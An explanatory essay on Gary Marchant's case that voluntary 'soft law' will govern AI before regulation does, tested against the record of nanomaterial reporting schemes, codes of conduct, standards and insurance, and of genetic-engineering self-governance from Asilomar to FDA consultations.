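# Gary Marchant on what nanotechnology and synthetic biology teach about governing AI

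## Who Marchant is and why he looks to earlier technologies

Gary Marchant is a professor of law at Arizona State University (ASU) who studies how governments, companies and professions govern new technologies. He has worked on genetics, human genome editing and nanotechnology, which engineers materials at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, and has recently turned to artificial intelligence (AI). He sees much the same pattern in one field after another, with comprehensive regulation coming late, if at all, and people relying in the meantime on voluntary rules such as codes of conduct, guidelines and private standards. He expects AI to follow that pattern. To judge how well voluntary rules are likely to work for AI, he and his co-authors look at how they worked for nanomaterials, genetic engineering and synthetic biology, which is the design and construction of organisms or their parts,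 often from DNA made to order.

### A geneticist among the regulators

Marchant trained as a geneticist before he became a lawyer. He grew up in Squamish, British Columbia, and according to ASU News' *Regents' Professor is leading scholar of law, policy and science*, he chose genetics at ten, after his mother kept him home from football practice to watch a documentary about it. He earned a doctorate in genetics from the University of British Columbia in 1986, then degrees in law and public policy from Harvard in 1990. Marchant's *Curriculum Vitae* lists nearly nine years at the Washington office of the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, where he practised environmental, workplace-safety and administrative law and represented clients before the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and other agencies. He moved to ASU in 1999 and has directed what is now its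 Center for Law, Science and Innovation since 2001.

Marchant came away from Washington unimpressed with how regulation works in practice. In a 2021 podcast from the Carnegie Council, which works on ethics in international affairs, he said that every regulatory programme he had worked on had serious flaws. He had seen rules that kept smaller firms out, rules that companies broke so widely that no agency could police them, and rules for products that no longer existed. He was speaking as a lawyer who had represented clients before the agencies, and some of his books take a similar view. Two of them, published by the press of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, cover the precautionary principle in European courts and the case against mandatory labels on genetically modified food. He has also helped to write voluntary rules, as chair since 2020 of a working group of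 the engineering society IEEE on how organisations should govern their use of AI.

### Soft law and hard law

Hard law means statutes and regulations that governments can enforce. In *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Marchant (2019) defines soft law as instruments that set substantive expectations of conduct but that governments cannot directly enforce.

Two labelling schemes show the difference. European Union law requires companies to label food that contains genetically modified ingredients. The American video-game industry set up its own Entertainment Software Rating Board to label games, to avoid labels mandated by Congress. A publisher that ignored the board would break an industry rule but not the law. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, Marchant's colleague at ASU, gave the games example in the Carnegie Council podcast.

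The term includes professional guidelines, certification schemes, best practices, and partnerships between agencies and companies. Marchant often has to explain that governments write soft law too, so the term does not just mean industry regulating itself. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he points to more than a dozen governments that had issued nonbinding guidelines on how companies developing driverless cars should behave.

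Soft law is defined by its lack of direct government enforcement, so the term is broad enough to cover both a company's page of ethical principles and a technical standard that insurers demand of their customers. There is little reason to expect the two to work equally well. A policymaker therefore learns rather little from a verdict on soft law in general, and the useful evidence comes from particular programmes.

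### Why comprehensive regulation comes late

Marchant's best-known reason for looking to earlier technologies is the pacing problem, the tendency of a technology to advance faster than the law that governs it. In *What Does the History of Technology Regulation Teach Us about Nano Oversight?* (2009), Marchant, Sylvester and Abbott wrote that the gap was widening because technology was speeding up while lawmaking institutions were slowing down. In their account, Congress faced more important issues than it could handle, partisan deadlock blocked action on most of them, and after legislating on a subject it might not return to it for years or decades. Agencies had to complete many analyses before issuing a rule, while facing pressure from interest groups and the threat of reversal in court.

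One of Marchant's examples comes from air pollution, and Andrew Askland retells it in his introduction to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). Congress wrote requirements for meeting the national ozone standard into a statute without allowing for the standard to change, although the same statute told the EPA to update it periodically. Once the standard changed, enforcing the old requirements as written would have been absurd. Askland remarks that anyone who took scientific progress seriously would have seen this coming, which makes the ozone case as much about careless drafting as about the speed of change. Hard law can remedy careless drafting, and most of the remedies Marchant listed in that book were of this kind: faster rulemaking, statutes that expire unless renewed, mandatory periodic reviews and specialised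 courts. His list also included self-regulation, as one entry among many.

By 2019 he had set four further obstacles beside the pacing problem, with AI in view.

- The uses of AI cross industries and the boundaries between agencies, so no single regulator can act for the whole. The 2009 article had made the same complaint about nanotechnology.
- The risks, the benefits and the direction of the technology are all uncertain, and a regulator who acts early has to guess.
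- Many of the harms that people fear lie outside any agency's remit. Agencies deal mostly with health, safety and the environment, while Marchant lists technological unemployment, biased algorithms, relationships between humans and machines, and existential risk from future superintelligence.
- Governments hesitate to burden an industry that they hope will beat its foreign competitors.

An agency's legal remit can prevent it from considering ethics. When the FDA was deciding whether to allow milk and meat from cloned animals, thousands of people wrote in with ethical and social objections. The agency replied that Congress had not given it the job of addressing moral, religious or ethical issues. Marchant and colleagues thought the reply was legally correct but short-sighted, because in one opinion poll 63 per cent of respondents wanted regulators to consider ethics as well as science when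 ruling on cloning and genetic modification. Soft law is not limited by a statutory remit, so people drafting a code of conduct can include any concern they have.

Marchant's evidence on competition is weaker. He said in the podcast that Europe had regulated biotechnology heavily and as a result had basically no biotechnology industry. That may be fair for genetically modified crops, but it is wrong for biotechnology as a whole, because the German company BioNTech had brought a Covid-19 vaccine to market only months earlier.

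From all this he concluded in 2019 that there would be no comprehensive regulation of AI for some time, unless a disaster provoked a drastic and poorly suited response. That forecast has been right for the United States. But the European Union adopted a comprehensive AI law in 2024 without such a disaster, though its legislators faced the same fast-moving technology, uncertainty and overlapping sectors as American legislators. (By the time of the podcast, Marchant had taken the European proposal into account and expected the rules to take two or three years to become final and binding.) The obstacles he describes therefore explain why legislation is slow and difficult, but don't show that it is impossible. At least two of them, partisan deadlock and fear of foreign competitors, are political and vary by country.

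### What the agencies told him about nanotechnology

Marchant traces his interest in soft law to a meeting about 15 years before the 2021 podcast. Officials from several US federal agencies met off the record to discuss how to regulate nanotechnology and how much to rely on hard or soft law. By his account, every agency said it would rely mainly on soft law and existing regulations for the next decade or so, because new regulations would take about ten years. He called this "a wake-up call".

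The agencies presumably chose voluntary programmes because they lacked what a binding rule requires. Such a rule needs an agreed definition of a nanomaterial, and inspectors need a reliable way to measure whether a given powder or coating meets it. Neither existed yet. Hazards were also hard to estimate. Toxicologists often judge a new chemical by the known hazards of chemicals with a similar structure, but Marchant and colleagues noted that this approach was of limited use for nanotechnology products, whose properties can differ from those of the same substance in bulk. A voluntary programme can start without any of this because nobody has to prove a violation.

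This obstacle is different from the pacing problem, although Marchant tends to treat them together. The agencies lacked knowledge, and would have lacked it even if the nanotechnology industry had stopped developing for a few years or Congress had been able to legislate faster. This seems to be his hardest argument to answer for starting with soft law, because it does not depend on the failings of Congress.

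The account rests on one man's memory of a private conversation. The meeting was held under the Chatham House rule, which forbids participants to reveal who said what, so there is no public record to check it against. Later events broadly fit his account. Marchant wrote in September 2021 that the United States still had no hard law specific to nanotechnology. That was slightly overstated, since a 2017 EPA rule required companies to report on certain nanoscale materials. But that rule came roughly a decade after the meeting and did not restrict the materials.

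### Turning history into a method

If governance was going to rely so heavily on voluntary rules, it made sense to ask how earlier technologies had fared. Marchant and colleagues made an early attempt in their 2009 article, which drew five lessons for nanotechnology: keep the public's trust, treat a new technology no more harshly than its rivals, make rules adaptable, take moral and social concerns seriously, and harmonise internationally. They illustrated each lesson with short episodes, including one about "Magic Nano", a bathroom cleaner sold in Germany in 2006. Within days, dozens of people complained of injuries from inhaling it, several went to hospital, and activists called for a worldwide moratorium on nanotechnology. Although the injuries were just as serious, public concern faded after the German government announced that the product contained no nanotechnology.

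The story also shows the limits of the method at that stage. The authors picked episodes to illustrate lessons and did not survey a set of programmes to count which ones worked. The wake-up call did not immediately make Marchant an advocate of soft law. The article barely mentions soft law, describing it as a promising way to begin international harmonisation. In its first lesson, the article cites surveys of public opinion and calls a formal regulatory scheme a prerequisite for maintaining public trust in nanotechnology.

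A decade later, Marchant's centre began a more systematic effort, a three-stage project on soft law for AI, with a grant from the Charles Koch Foundation. The stages covered past uses of soft law in other technologies, current soft law for AI, and ways to make future soft law more effective and credible. ASU News' *ASU experts produce special Jurimetrics issue on soft law* (2021) describes the first stage, a special issue of *Jurimetrics*, a journal of law, science and technology. The project commissioned four case studies, by Diana Bowman of ASU on nanotechnology, Yvonne Stevens of ASU on the life sciences, Cary Coglianese of the University of Pennsylvania on environmental technologies, and Adam Thierer of George Mason University on information and communication technologies. Marchant, Gutierrez and Lucille Tournas introduced the issue and drew the studies together in its closing article,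 *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Historical Uses of Soft Law Governance* (2020). The detailed findings on nanomaterials and biology are therefore mainly Bowman's and Stevens's, and Marchant's contribution is the framing and comparison.

The organisers wanted to know which incentives persuade organisations to follow soft law, what kinds of organisation sign up, and what can stand in for government enforcement. The centre had a stake in the answers, having presented soft law in its announcement as an alternative to regulatory frameworks that "can hinder innovation and quickly become outdated". Even so, Marchant described the studies' findings in the podcast as mixed, with some successes and many failures. A harder problem is that the history of soft law in one field cannot show how that field would have fared under a statute, which is the comparison a legislator most needs.

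He has since applied the method to quantum technology, which includes computers, sensors and communications that exploit quantum physics. *Learning From Emerging Technology Governance for Guiding Quantum Technology* (Marchant, Bazzi and colleagues, 2024) draws 15 lessons from biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI. AI, which the *Jurimetrics* studies were meant to help govern, had by then become one of the precedents. The paper also reviews seven types of governance framework and arrives at eight "pillars" of governance. The balance between soft and hard law is only one of these, and others include coordination, transparency, the protection of small firms, and national security.

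### The thesis

Marchant's position is more modest than some of his titles. The 2021 essay has "Best Way" in its heading, but the text adapts Churchill's remark about democracy and suggests that soft law may be the worst form of governance except for all the others. In the 2019 paper, Marchant calls soft law measures a second-best solution, but "often the only game in town, at least initially". He expects hard law to follow piece by piece, supports it where it is feasible, and regards both kinds as essential. His more recent *Private Standards as Liability Shields* combines the two, proposing that American states pass statutes to protect AI systems from liability if they conform to recognised voluntary risk-management standards.

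The phrase "the only game in town" means only that no other instrument is available. A voluntary code may be all there is in the early years of a technology and still change nobody's behaviour, which is why the record of past programmes matters so much to Marchant's case.

The advantages he claims for soft law are mostly practical. Those who write it can adopt and revise it quickly, try several versions at once, address any concern they like, and apply it across borders. It can also help companies and their critics cooperate, whereas rulemaking tends to make them adversaries. Some of these advantages also cause problems. Because anyone can write soft law, there is soon too much of it, and Marchant recalls that a nanotechnology company might face about eight different standards for managing the same risks.

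Marchant acknowledges that soft law has weaknesses. Only responsible companies comply with it, and the wording is often too vague to tell whether a company has complied. It also reassures the public less than regulation does, which is a serious admission because ten years earlier he had called regulation a prerequisite for trust. Companies can also use soft law for ethics washing, publishing principles to appear responsible without acting on them. When the ethicist Wendell Wallach asked him in the podcast whether industry might use soft law to thwart effective regulation, Marchant agreed that companies can misuse it and said that this had happened with the earlier technologies as well as with AI.

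His main answer is indirect enforcement, where the pressure to follow soft law comes from parties other than a regulator applying a binding rule. An insurer can refuse cover, a journal can reject a paper, a funder can withhold a grant, and a court can treat an accepted standard as the measure of reasonable care. Marchant saw one version of this as a regulatory lawyer, when companies that worried about misuse of their products began enforcing soft law through their supply chains.

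## Nanomaterials: voluntary reporting, codes of conduct and insurance

The American agencies that told Marchant they would rely on soft law for nanotechnology knew little about the materials that companies were making. To learn more, the EPA ran the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program from January 2008 to December 2009. The program asked companies to submit data on their products voluntarily, but most ignored it.

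### What the EPA asked for and what it received

The programme had two tiers. In the basic tier, the EPA asked companies to submit within six months whatever they already knew about a material: its physical and chemical properties, hazards and uses, how people might be exposed to it, and what precautions the companies took. Companies that joined the in-depth tier would also sponsor new tests, following a plan they drew up with the agency.

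To recruit participants, the EPA approached more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations and presented at over 30 meetings, according to its *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009). Only 16 companies and associations had sent anything by the July 2008 deadline. The EPA kept accepting submissions, and Abbott, Marchant and Corley (2012) put the final total at 31 companies and 132 materials in *Soft Law Oversight Mechanisms for Nanotechnology*. Four companies joined the program's in-depth tier.

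To estimate how much it had missed, the EPA compared the submissions it held by September 2008 with a public database of nanomaterials for sale and a public inventory of consumer products whose makers appeared to claim nanoscale ingredients. About 90 per cent of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market were missing from the submissions. This figure is rough because neither list was a verified record of American production, and because the EPA counted each size and form of a chemical as a separate material, so titanium dioxide particles of 10 and 20 nanometres counted as two. When it counted chemicals instead, nearly two-thirds were missing.

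Companies readily described what a material was and what it was for, but very few sent studies of its toxicity or of what happens to it in the environment, which the EPA needed most. Many also marked some of their data as confidential, which limited what the EPA could tell the public.

The EPA nevertheless called the programme successful at its midpoint. It said that it had obtained valuable data it could not otherwise have gathered in less than a year, and that the submissions covered 12 of the 14 nanomaterials the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had chosen for international safety testing. That coverage does suggest that the programme reached the commercially important materials better than the 90 per cent figure implies. In *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009), the Environmental Defense Fund, an American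 environmental group, treated the same report as an admission of failure. The EPA's own advisory committee had proposed in 2005 to judge such a programme by its participation rate and the amount and quality of the information, and on those criteria the environmental group had the stronger argument.

### Why companies stayed out

A company making a nanoscale coating in 2008 would have had to spend staff time to join the basic tier of the EPA's voluntary nanomaterials programme, and pay for tests to join the in-depth tier. The EPA offered very little in return. An earlier voluntary EPA programme, the National Environmental Performance Track, had rewarded companies with fewer inspections and faster permits, but the nanomaterials programme offered no such benefits.

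Joining also carried risks, according to Abbott and colleagues, who drew largely on what people from industry and government said at a 2011 conference at ASU. Companies worried about attracting attention from regulators, activists and journalists, and they did not know how the EPA would use their data. Some were unsure whether their products met the programme's definition of nanotechnology, and others did not want their products called nanotechnology.

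The worry about regulators was well founded. The EPA flagged 18 of the submitted materials as possibly "new" chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main American chemicals statute. The act requires manufacturers to notify the agency before they start commercial production of a new chemical. The EPA's list of the programme's achievements included helping to identify several companies that should have filed notices for their carbon nanotubes and fullerenes (cage-shaped carbon molecules). This was a sensible use of the data, but it gave other companies a reason not to volunteer theirs.

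A company that reported nothing faced no penalty and would gain as much as anyone from better-informed rules. The companies with the most worrying test results presumably had the least reason to share them, so the submissions may have made even the materials they covered look safer than they were.

The British government had already had the same problem. Its Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) opened a two-year voluntary reporting scheme in September 2006. The minister, Lord Rooker, called it critical that as many organisations as possible take part (Chemistry World, *UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs launches voluntary reporting scheme*). By May 2008 Defra had nine submissions, seven from industry and two from academia, and none had arrived in the latest quarter (Bergeson, *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*, 2008).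 The total had reached 11 by the next quarterly update.

The EPA had concluded from other countries' schemes that such programs needed confidentiality, outreach and deadlines. It provided all three and attracted 31 companies, more than the British scheme but still few for a much larger economy. Better administration did not change companies' basic incentives. Diana Bowman concluded in her 2020 case study for Marchant's project that the voluntary calls for data had "failed to achieve their objectives", and Marchant and colleagues repeated this conclusion in their 2024 paper on quantum technology.

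### Eleven programmes and a five-stage test

The EPA programme was one of eleven that Abbott and colleagues reviewed in 2012. To compare them, the authors used a test that Kenneth Abbott, a law professor at ASU, had developed with Duncan Snidal. It divides the work of regulating into five stages:

- **Agenda setting:** persuading the relevant people that an issue needs attention, and gathering basic information about it.
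- **Negotiation:** drafting and agreeing on standards of conduct.
- **Implementation:** getting organisations to put those standards into practice.
- **Monitoring:** checking who has adopted the standards and who complies.
- **Enforcement:** penalising breaches, or at least giving organisations a reason to comply.

All eleven programmes had done some agenda setting, and several had produced standards, but few did much about implementation. The authors found that none made any significant provision for monitoring or offered significant incentives to comply. They also asked how much a programme's standards would require anyone to change. A vague standard can appear to have high compliance only because nobody can say what would breach it.

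After consulting the public, the European Commission adopted a code of conduct for nanotechnology research in 2008. The code set out seven principles, including precaution, sustainability and accountability, and the Commission asked member states to encourage research organisations to follow them. One principle is that research should be "safe, ethical and contribute to sustainable development", which is so broad that hardly any researcher would say their work violates it. The Commission later learned from consultations that few people knew of the code and that its general wording made it hard to apply. It responded with a self-assessment tool called the CodeMeter. It had planned to revise the code every two years, but had not done so by February 2012.

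Marchant spoke more warmly of the code in the 2021 Carnegie Council podcast. He said it "gave companies something to target" and that companies that did not follow it were clearly out of bounds. This is hard to reconcile with the 2012 review he co-wrote, which attributed the code's limited effect to weak participation and warned that broad principles let organisations interpret their commitments to suit themselves. The code was also about research and was addressed first to governments. The 2012 review deserves more weight, because it rests on the Commission's own findings and his podcast remarks were off the cuff.

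The Responsible NanoCode, launched in Britain in the same year, was aimed more directly at business. Its founders were the Royal Society, the investment firm Insight Investment, an industry association and a government-backed network. They also wrote seven principles, and asked companies to comply with each one or explain why they had not. They gave examples of good practice but set no standards that an auditor could check. To avoid conflicts of interest, they refused money from anyone involved in commercial nanotechnology, and the project languished when the recession cut public and charitable funding. The GoodNanoGuide, an online guide to workplace safety, did take industry money, and its director said this reduced its credibility with some groups. A voluntary programme needs money for the later stages of the test, and the companies with the most to give are the ones it is supposed to restrain.

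DuPont, the chemical company, and the Environmental Defense Fund (then called Environmental Defense) got further with their Nano Risk Framework. They began work in 2005 and published the final version in 2007. It takes a company through six steps:

1. Describe the material and its intended use.
2. Profile its life cycle, from manufacture to disposal.
3. Evaluate the risks.
4. Assess ways of managing them.
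5. Decide, document the decision and act on it.
6. Review the decision as new information arrives.

A manager can follow these instructions. DuPont tried them on three nanomaterials and shared the paperwork, and the partners ran training sessions, so the framework does fairly well on implementation. By March 2011 people had downloaded it about 10,000 times, but there was little public information about how many companies had used it or what they had changed as a result. The framework also lets each company choose its own target level of safety. Critics thought it too onerous for small firms, and several activist groups rejected it because business had played the leading role.

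The criticism about monitoring applies less to CENARIOS, a European risk-management scheme that provided for audits by the testing company TÜV SÜD before a business could use its label. But Abbott and colleagues found no public sign of activity after the scheme published its certification standard in 2008. The programme with the strongest checks on paper seems to have stalled, so adding an audit does not help if companies have no reason to submit to one.

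The test assesses a programme's design, and the authors inferred from the missing stages that the effects would be modest. They did not measure how companies behaved, which would have been difficult without monitoring.

The most telling case in the review may be the NanoSafety Consortium for Carbon, which twelve companies founded in March 2010. The EPA had begun requiring a 90-day inhalation study for each new carbon nanotube product, and the companies wanted to negotiate a cheaper programme of tests on a representative set of materials. They sent the agency a proposal in April 2011. Two years earlier, the EPA had asked the whole industry to volunteer for testing and recruited four companies. The consortium was voluntary too, but its members faced a costly legal requirement if they did nothing.

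### Workplace guidance and technical standards

Some voluntary measures lasted longer. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), an American government research body, has no power to regulate. In 2005 it issued a practical guide to handling nanomaterials at work, which it had updated by 2009, and it later recommended exposure limits and working practices for particular materials, including titanium dioxide. It also worked directly with employers. Such advice is useful to an employer whose new nanomaterial has no legal exposure limit, and the employer can follow it without reporting anything. The EPA also consulted NIOSH about precautions for new nanomaterials it was reviewing, so the institute's advice could influence binding decisions.

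The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, set up a nanotechnology committee in 2005. The committee had published 23 standards by the time of the 2012 review and 110 by 2024, according to Marchant and colleagues. Many deal with terminology and measurement, which American agencies said they lacked. Others deal with managing risk, including a 2011 standard for evaluating the risks of nanomaterials that was based on the DuPont framework. In the podcast, Marchant described nanotechnology as a turning point for standards bodies. He said they had mostly written technical rules about whether one device would fit another, and now became something like "quasi-regulators".

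Marchant and colleagues argue that international bodies such as ISO and the OECD influenced the governance of nanotechnology more than individual voluntary programmes did. They say that companies readily adopt ISO standards because industry writes them to fill gaps it has noticed. This is plausible, particularly for terminology and measurement, since buyers and sellers both benefit from meaning the same thing by "nanotube". A standard that requires costly precautions offers no such mutual benefit. The number of published standards also doesn't show how many companies follow the ones on risk, or whether their workers are safer.

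### Liability and insurance

Marchant (2014) conceded in *'Soft Law' Mechanisms for Nanotechnology* that participation in voluntary programmes had been disappointing, and proposed using liability and insurance to get companies to join.

With little regulation in place and the public uneasy, Marchant thought it highly likely that people would sue over injuries from nanomaterials. A jury would have to decide whether the company had taken reasonable precautions, and jurors who know that a product has caused harm tend to judge earlier precautions harshly. He argued that a company that had followed a recognised risk programme could say it had done its best with what was known at the time, while one that had declined to join when others in the industry had joined would look careless. Insurers that expected to pay for such verdicts would have their own reasons to press for good practice. In a summary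 for his centre's blog, *Nanotechnology, Soft Law, Tort Liability and Insurance*, Marchant wrote that insurers "should insist" on a programme as a condition of cover.

Paddock (2014), in *Nanotechnology Governance*, thought that codes were already creating a standard of care, the benchmark against which courts judge negligence. If so, a company could lose a negligence case for ignoring a code it had never signed. This would provide the enforcement that Abbott and colleagues had found missing, without new legislation.

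The threat of liability can also discourage openness, because a company that tests its product and discovers a hazard has produced evidence for a future plaintiff. For this reason, the legal scholar David Dana had proposed some protection from liability for companies that voluntarily test their nanotechnology products. Marchant's argument also depends on injuries that people can trace to a product. Ten years later, he and his colleagues reported no evidence of a new wave of diseases like mesothelioma or silicosis among workers who make nanomaterials, and concluded that the early warnings had been exaggerated. Such diseases can take decades to appear, but for now the lawsuits look less likely than they did in 2014, so the pressure on companies is presumably weaker.

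In 2014 Marchant described what insurers could do, but in the 2021 podcast he said they had already filled the gap left by slow regulators. He said insurers could put requirements in place "instantly", and that this had a "huge impact" on how companies handled nanotechnology in many cases. He did not name an insurer, a policy or a company.

Some evidence suggests that insurers took an interest in nanotechnology. The reinsurer Swiss Re called for a precautionary approach in 2004, and Abbott and colleagues mention insurers among the organisations that had endorsed the DuPont framework or cited it favourably. Neither fact shows that an insurer refused cover or that a company changed its practices to obtain it. Insurers may have had an effect after 2014, or through private contracts that outsiders do not see, but the four lessons that Marchant and colleagues drew from nanotechnology in 2024 do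 not include insurance. Without policy wordings, underwriting questionnaires or refusals of cover to settle the matter, "huge impact" is best treated as a hypothesis. The question matters for AI because insurance is one of the main forms of indirect enforcement that Marchant proposes for it.

### Binding rules in the United States and Europe

Marchant's 2021 statement that the United States had no hard law specific to nanotechnology overlooks both the reporting rule and earlier binding EPA rules on carbon nanotubes, which his own 2012 review cites. One of these, issued in May 2011, required manufacturers of certain multi-walled nanotubes to notify the agency before putting them to a significant new use. Between January 2005 and the end of 2008, the EPA also reviewed more than fifty notices for new nanoscale chemicals. Where it saw a need, it limited their uses, required gloves and respirators,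 restricted releases into the environment or ordered tests.

These measures were enforceable and applied to particular nanomaterials, but the United States had no statute for nanotechnology as a whole. Marchant and colleagues came closer to describing this in 2024, when they wrote that the country had relied on existing regulatory tools and had chosen a path without "new, nano-specific provisions". Even that wording is hard to reconcile with the reporting rule that the EPA issued in January 2017. Arnold & Porter's *EPA Issues Final Rule Requiring Reporting on Nanoscale Substances* (2017) called it the first federal environmental regulation to impose reporting requirements specifically for nanoscale materials.

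The 2017 rule requires companies to report much of what the EPA had requested in the basic tier of its voluntary programme. Manufacturers and processors must report a material's chemical identity, production volume, manufacturing methods, likely exposures and releases, and any existing information on its health and environmental effects. According to EPA (2017), they report once for each existing form of a material covered by the rule, and must report new forms before making or processing them. They need only report information they have or can reasonably obtain, so the rule does not replace the in-depth tier, in which companies were to produce new test data.

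The rule was still in force in November 2025, when the EPA included it in a routine renewal of its paperwork approvals. Its results are less clear. In *Chemical-Specific Rules under the Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(a)* (2020), the EPA cut its estimate of the number of responses from 1,043 to 285. Those are forecasts for budgeting paperwork, so they cannot show whether mandatory reporting brought in more than the 132 materials that companies had reported voluntarily.

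The EPA held its first public meeting on a voluntary scheme in June 2005, and the compulsory rule came eleven and a half years later. The agency had known since January 2009 that its data left out most of the market, and it noted in a report that month that Canada was already preparing a mandatory survey. The dates alone do not show whether the voluntary programme delayed the American rule or helped the EPA to write it, but the agency said it had learned from the programme how to structure reporting requirements.

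European legislators acted sooner on consumer products. Some members of the European Parliament had failed to get nanomaterials written into the EU's general chemicals law. In November 2009 they succeeded with cosmetics, in a regulation that requires companies to label nanoscale ingredients and submit safety data. A 2011 regulation requires labels on food that contains engineered nanomaterials. Both regulations were still law in 2024.

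American officials had said that binding rules would have to wait for definitions and methods of measurement. The European legislators wrote a separate definition into each law, so they did not need one that applied everywhere. This weakens the argument that ignorance forced governments to start with soft law, at least for duties to label or disclose. The argument is stronger for exposure limits and bans on particular uses, because regulators need to know which materials are dangerous, and at what dose, before they can set them.

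## Genetic engineering, synthetic biology and CRISPR: when scientists and companies govern themselves

Molecular biologists restricted their own experiments three decades before the EPA asked nanotechnology companies for data. In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford made the first recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Much of the work that followed used *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg and others feared that an altered strain might carry cancer-causing genes to laboratory staff and then to the public. As Rubin and Sax recount in *Administrative Guidance and Genetically Modified Food* (2018), Berg chaired an eleven-member committee that published a letter setting out the dangers in 1974. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American biomedical research, responded that October by creating an advisory committee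 on recombinant DNA.

In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed on guidelines for genetic engineering experiments. Experiments that seemed riskier needed stronger containment, and a few had to wait until more was known. Marchant wrote in 2019 that the conference "pioneered the soft law governance of technology".

The guidelines were voluntary for little more than a year. In 1976 the NIH issued its own version and required the researchers it funded to follow it. A biologist who ignored the rules then risked losing a grant, so Asilomar is an early case of indirect enforcement as well as self-restraint. The scientists also had unusually good reasons to cooperate. Their profession was small, many of them depended on the same funder, and their own staff would have been the first to fall ill if something had gone wrong.

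Rubin and Sax write that millions of recombinant DNA experiments have led to no reported public health incidents. That record doesn't show how much the guidelines achieved, because the original danger may have been smaller than Berg feared. Marchant and colleagues note in their 2024 paper on quantum technology that genes move between species quite often in nature.

Blue and Hogan (2024) object to the model of governance that Asilomar established, in which experts at an invitation-only conference draw up the principles. The public had no say in which risks were acceptable, though it later had to decide whether to eat the products.

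### Two voluntary programmes for genetically modified food

Marchant and colleagues discuss two programmes for genetically modified food under the heading that some soft law can succeed, although the first programme failed. In 2001 the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology, a project funded by a charitable trust, brought together companies such as Monsanto, DuPont and General Mills with farmers, academics, and consumer and environmental groups. Professional mediators ran the talks. The organisers planned five meetings over 16 months, but the group held 11 over two years, along with at least 46 smaller meetings and calls. Whole Foods, the grocery chain, withdrew in December 2002. The 18 remaining members disbanded in May 2003 without issuing any recommendations.

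The forum's participants had agreed on general principles but not on the details, according to the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology's *The Stakeholder Forum on Agricultural Biotechnology* (2003), and they decided that an incomplete package would serve no useful purpose. According to a press report that CropChoice reposted, which was based partly on unnamed sources, the talks failed because consumer groups and some food companies wanted a new law, while Monsanto in particular preferred to adjust the existing system. A compromise would have tried administrative changes first and then, if those failed, a joint appeal to Congress, but the two camps could not agree on how detailed the proposal for legislation should be.

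Marchant and colleagues think the forum came close to an agreement, and wonder how much of the conflict of the next two decades it might have prevented. If the press report is right, they overstate how close it came, because the members disagreed about whether the country needed a new statute at all. The forum's failure is also an odd test of soft law, because its members were negotiating reforms to federal regulation, which is hard law, rather than a code for themselves to follow. The project's director, Mike Rodemeyer, told BioWorld that the talks had at least helped to reduce polarisation.

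The second programme is the FDA's safety consultation. Since the 1990s the agency has invited developers of genetically modified foods to submit safety data before they sell a product. Its scientists review the data, and when they have no further questions, the agency tells the developer so in writing. In January 2001 the FDA proposed to make the process compulsory, but it never finished the rule. According to Marchant and colleagues, every company that has brought such a food to the American market has gone through the consultation anyway. In February 2024 the FDA extended the voluntary process to foods from gene-edited plants.

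This is a far better result than the EPA got with nanomaterials. Marchant and colleagues suggest that food developers comply because they would lose the trust of regulators and the public if they refused.

Rubin and Sax give a less comfortable explanation, which is that the consultation is "voluntary in name, but virtually compelled in fact". A company that sells food in the United States has to deal with the FDA for as long as it stays in business, so it will hesitate to refuse a request even if it thinks the request goes beyond the law. *Governance by the Backdoor*, a law article on the agency's methods, describes a wider pattern in which the FDA can use its enforcement and licensing powers to obtain concessions without the procedures a formal rule would require.

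Both explanations predict perfect compliance, so the compliance rate cannot settle the disagreement. They also overlap, since losing a regulator's trust hurts a company mainly because of what the regulator can do. The consultation still counts as soft law, as no rule obliges a company to take part. But it is evidence for voluntary rules backed by a powerful regulator, and is little guide to how companies would treat a code without that backing. The FDA also offers a reward that the EPA's programme lacked, a letter that a developer about to launch a product can show to nervous buyers.

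Rubin and Sax would have preferred a formal rule, with a public comment period, because the subject is so controversial. They think open debate might have reassured consumers and given smaller companies a chance to be heard. By late 2017 the FDA's database held 73 submissions from Monsanto and two from Okanagan Specialty Fruits, a small apple developer.

### When companies ask for binding rules

Most American regulation of biotechnology is hard law, and Marchant and colleagues draw a warning from it. In 1986 the White House issued the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided the new products among existing agencies under existing statutes. Marchant and colleagues say the government acted partly to head off stricter bills and partly because companies, fearing different rules in every state, asked for federal ones. But the article they cite for the lobbying dates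 from 1990, so it is better evidence that companies wanted federal regulation in general than that they had asked for this framework.

The rules then proved hard to relax. Evidence accumulated that genetically modified crops were no riskier than conventional ones, and Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden each told the agencies to simplify their requirements, but the agencies made only minor changes. In December 2024, a federal court in California struck down one of these changes, a 2020 Department of Agriculture rule that exempted some gene-edited plants.

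Marchant and colleagues say that regulation directly costs more than $35 million for each genetically modified product, out of a total development cost of over $100 million, and that the regulatory process can add a decade. One of their sources for the costs is a consultancy report hosted by CropLife, the industry's trade association. Few organisations can pay that much. Ingo Potrykus, who created Golden Rice, a crop engineered to supply vitamin A, complained that a few rich companies had a "de facto monopoly" on the technology. Most university, humanitarian and small-company projects disappeared.

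Voluntary programmes are not necessarily easier for small developers. Monsanto dominated the voluntary consultation as well, although the cost of the binding approvals may explain that too. The Pew organisers wanted a small-business owner in their forum but could not keep one, probably because a small firm can hardly spare someone for two years of meetings.

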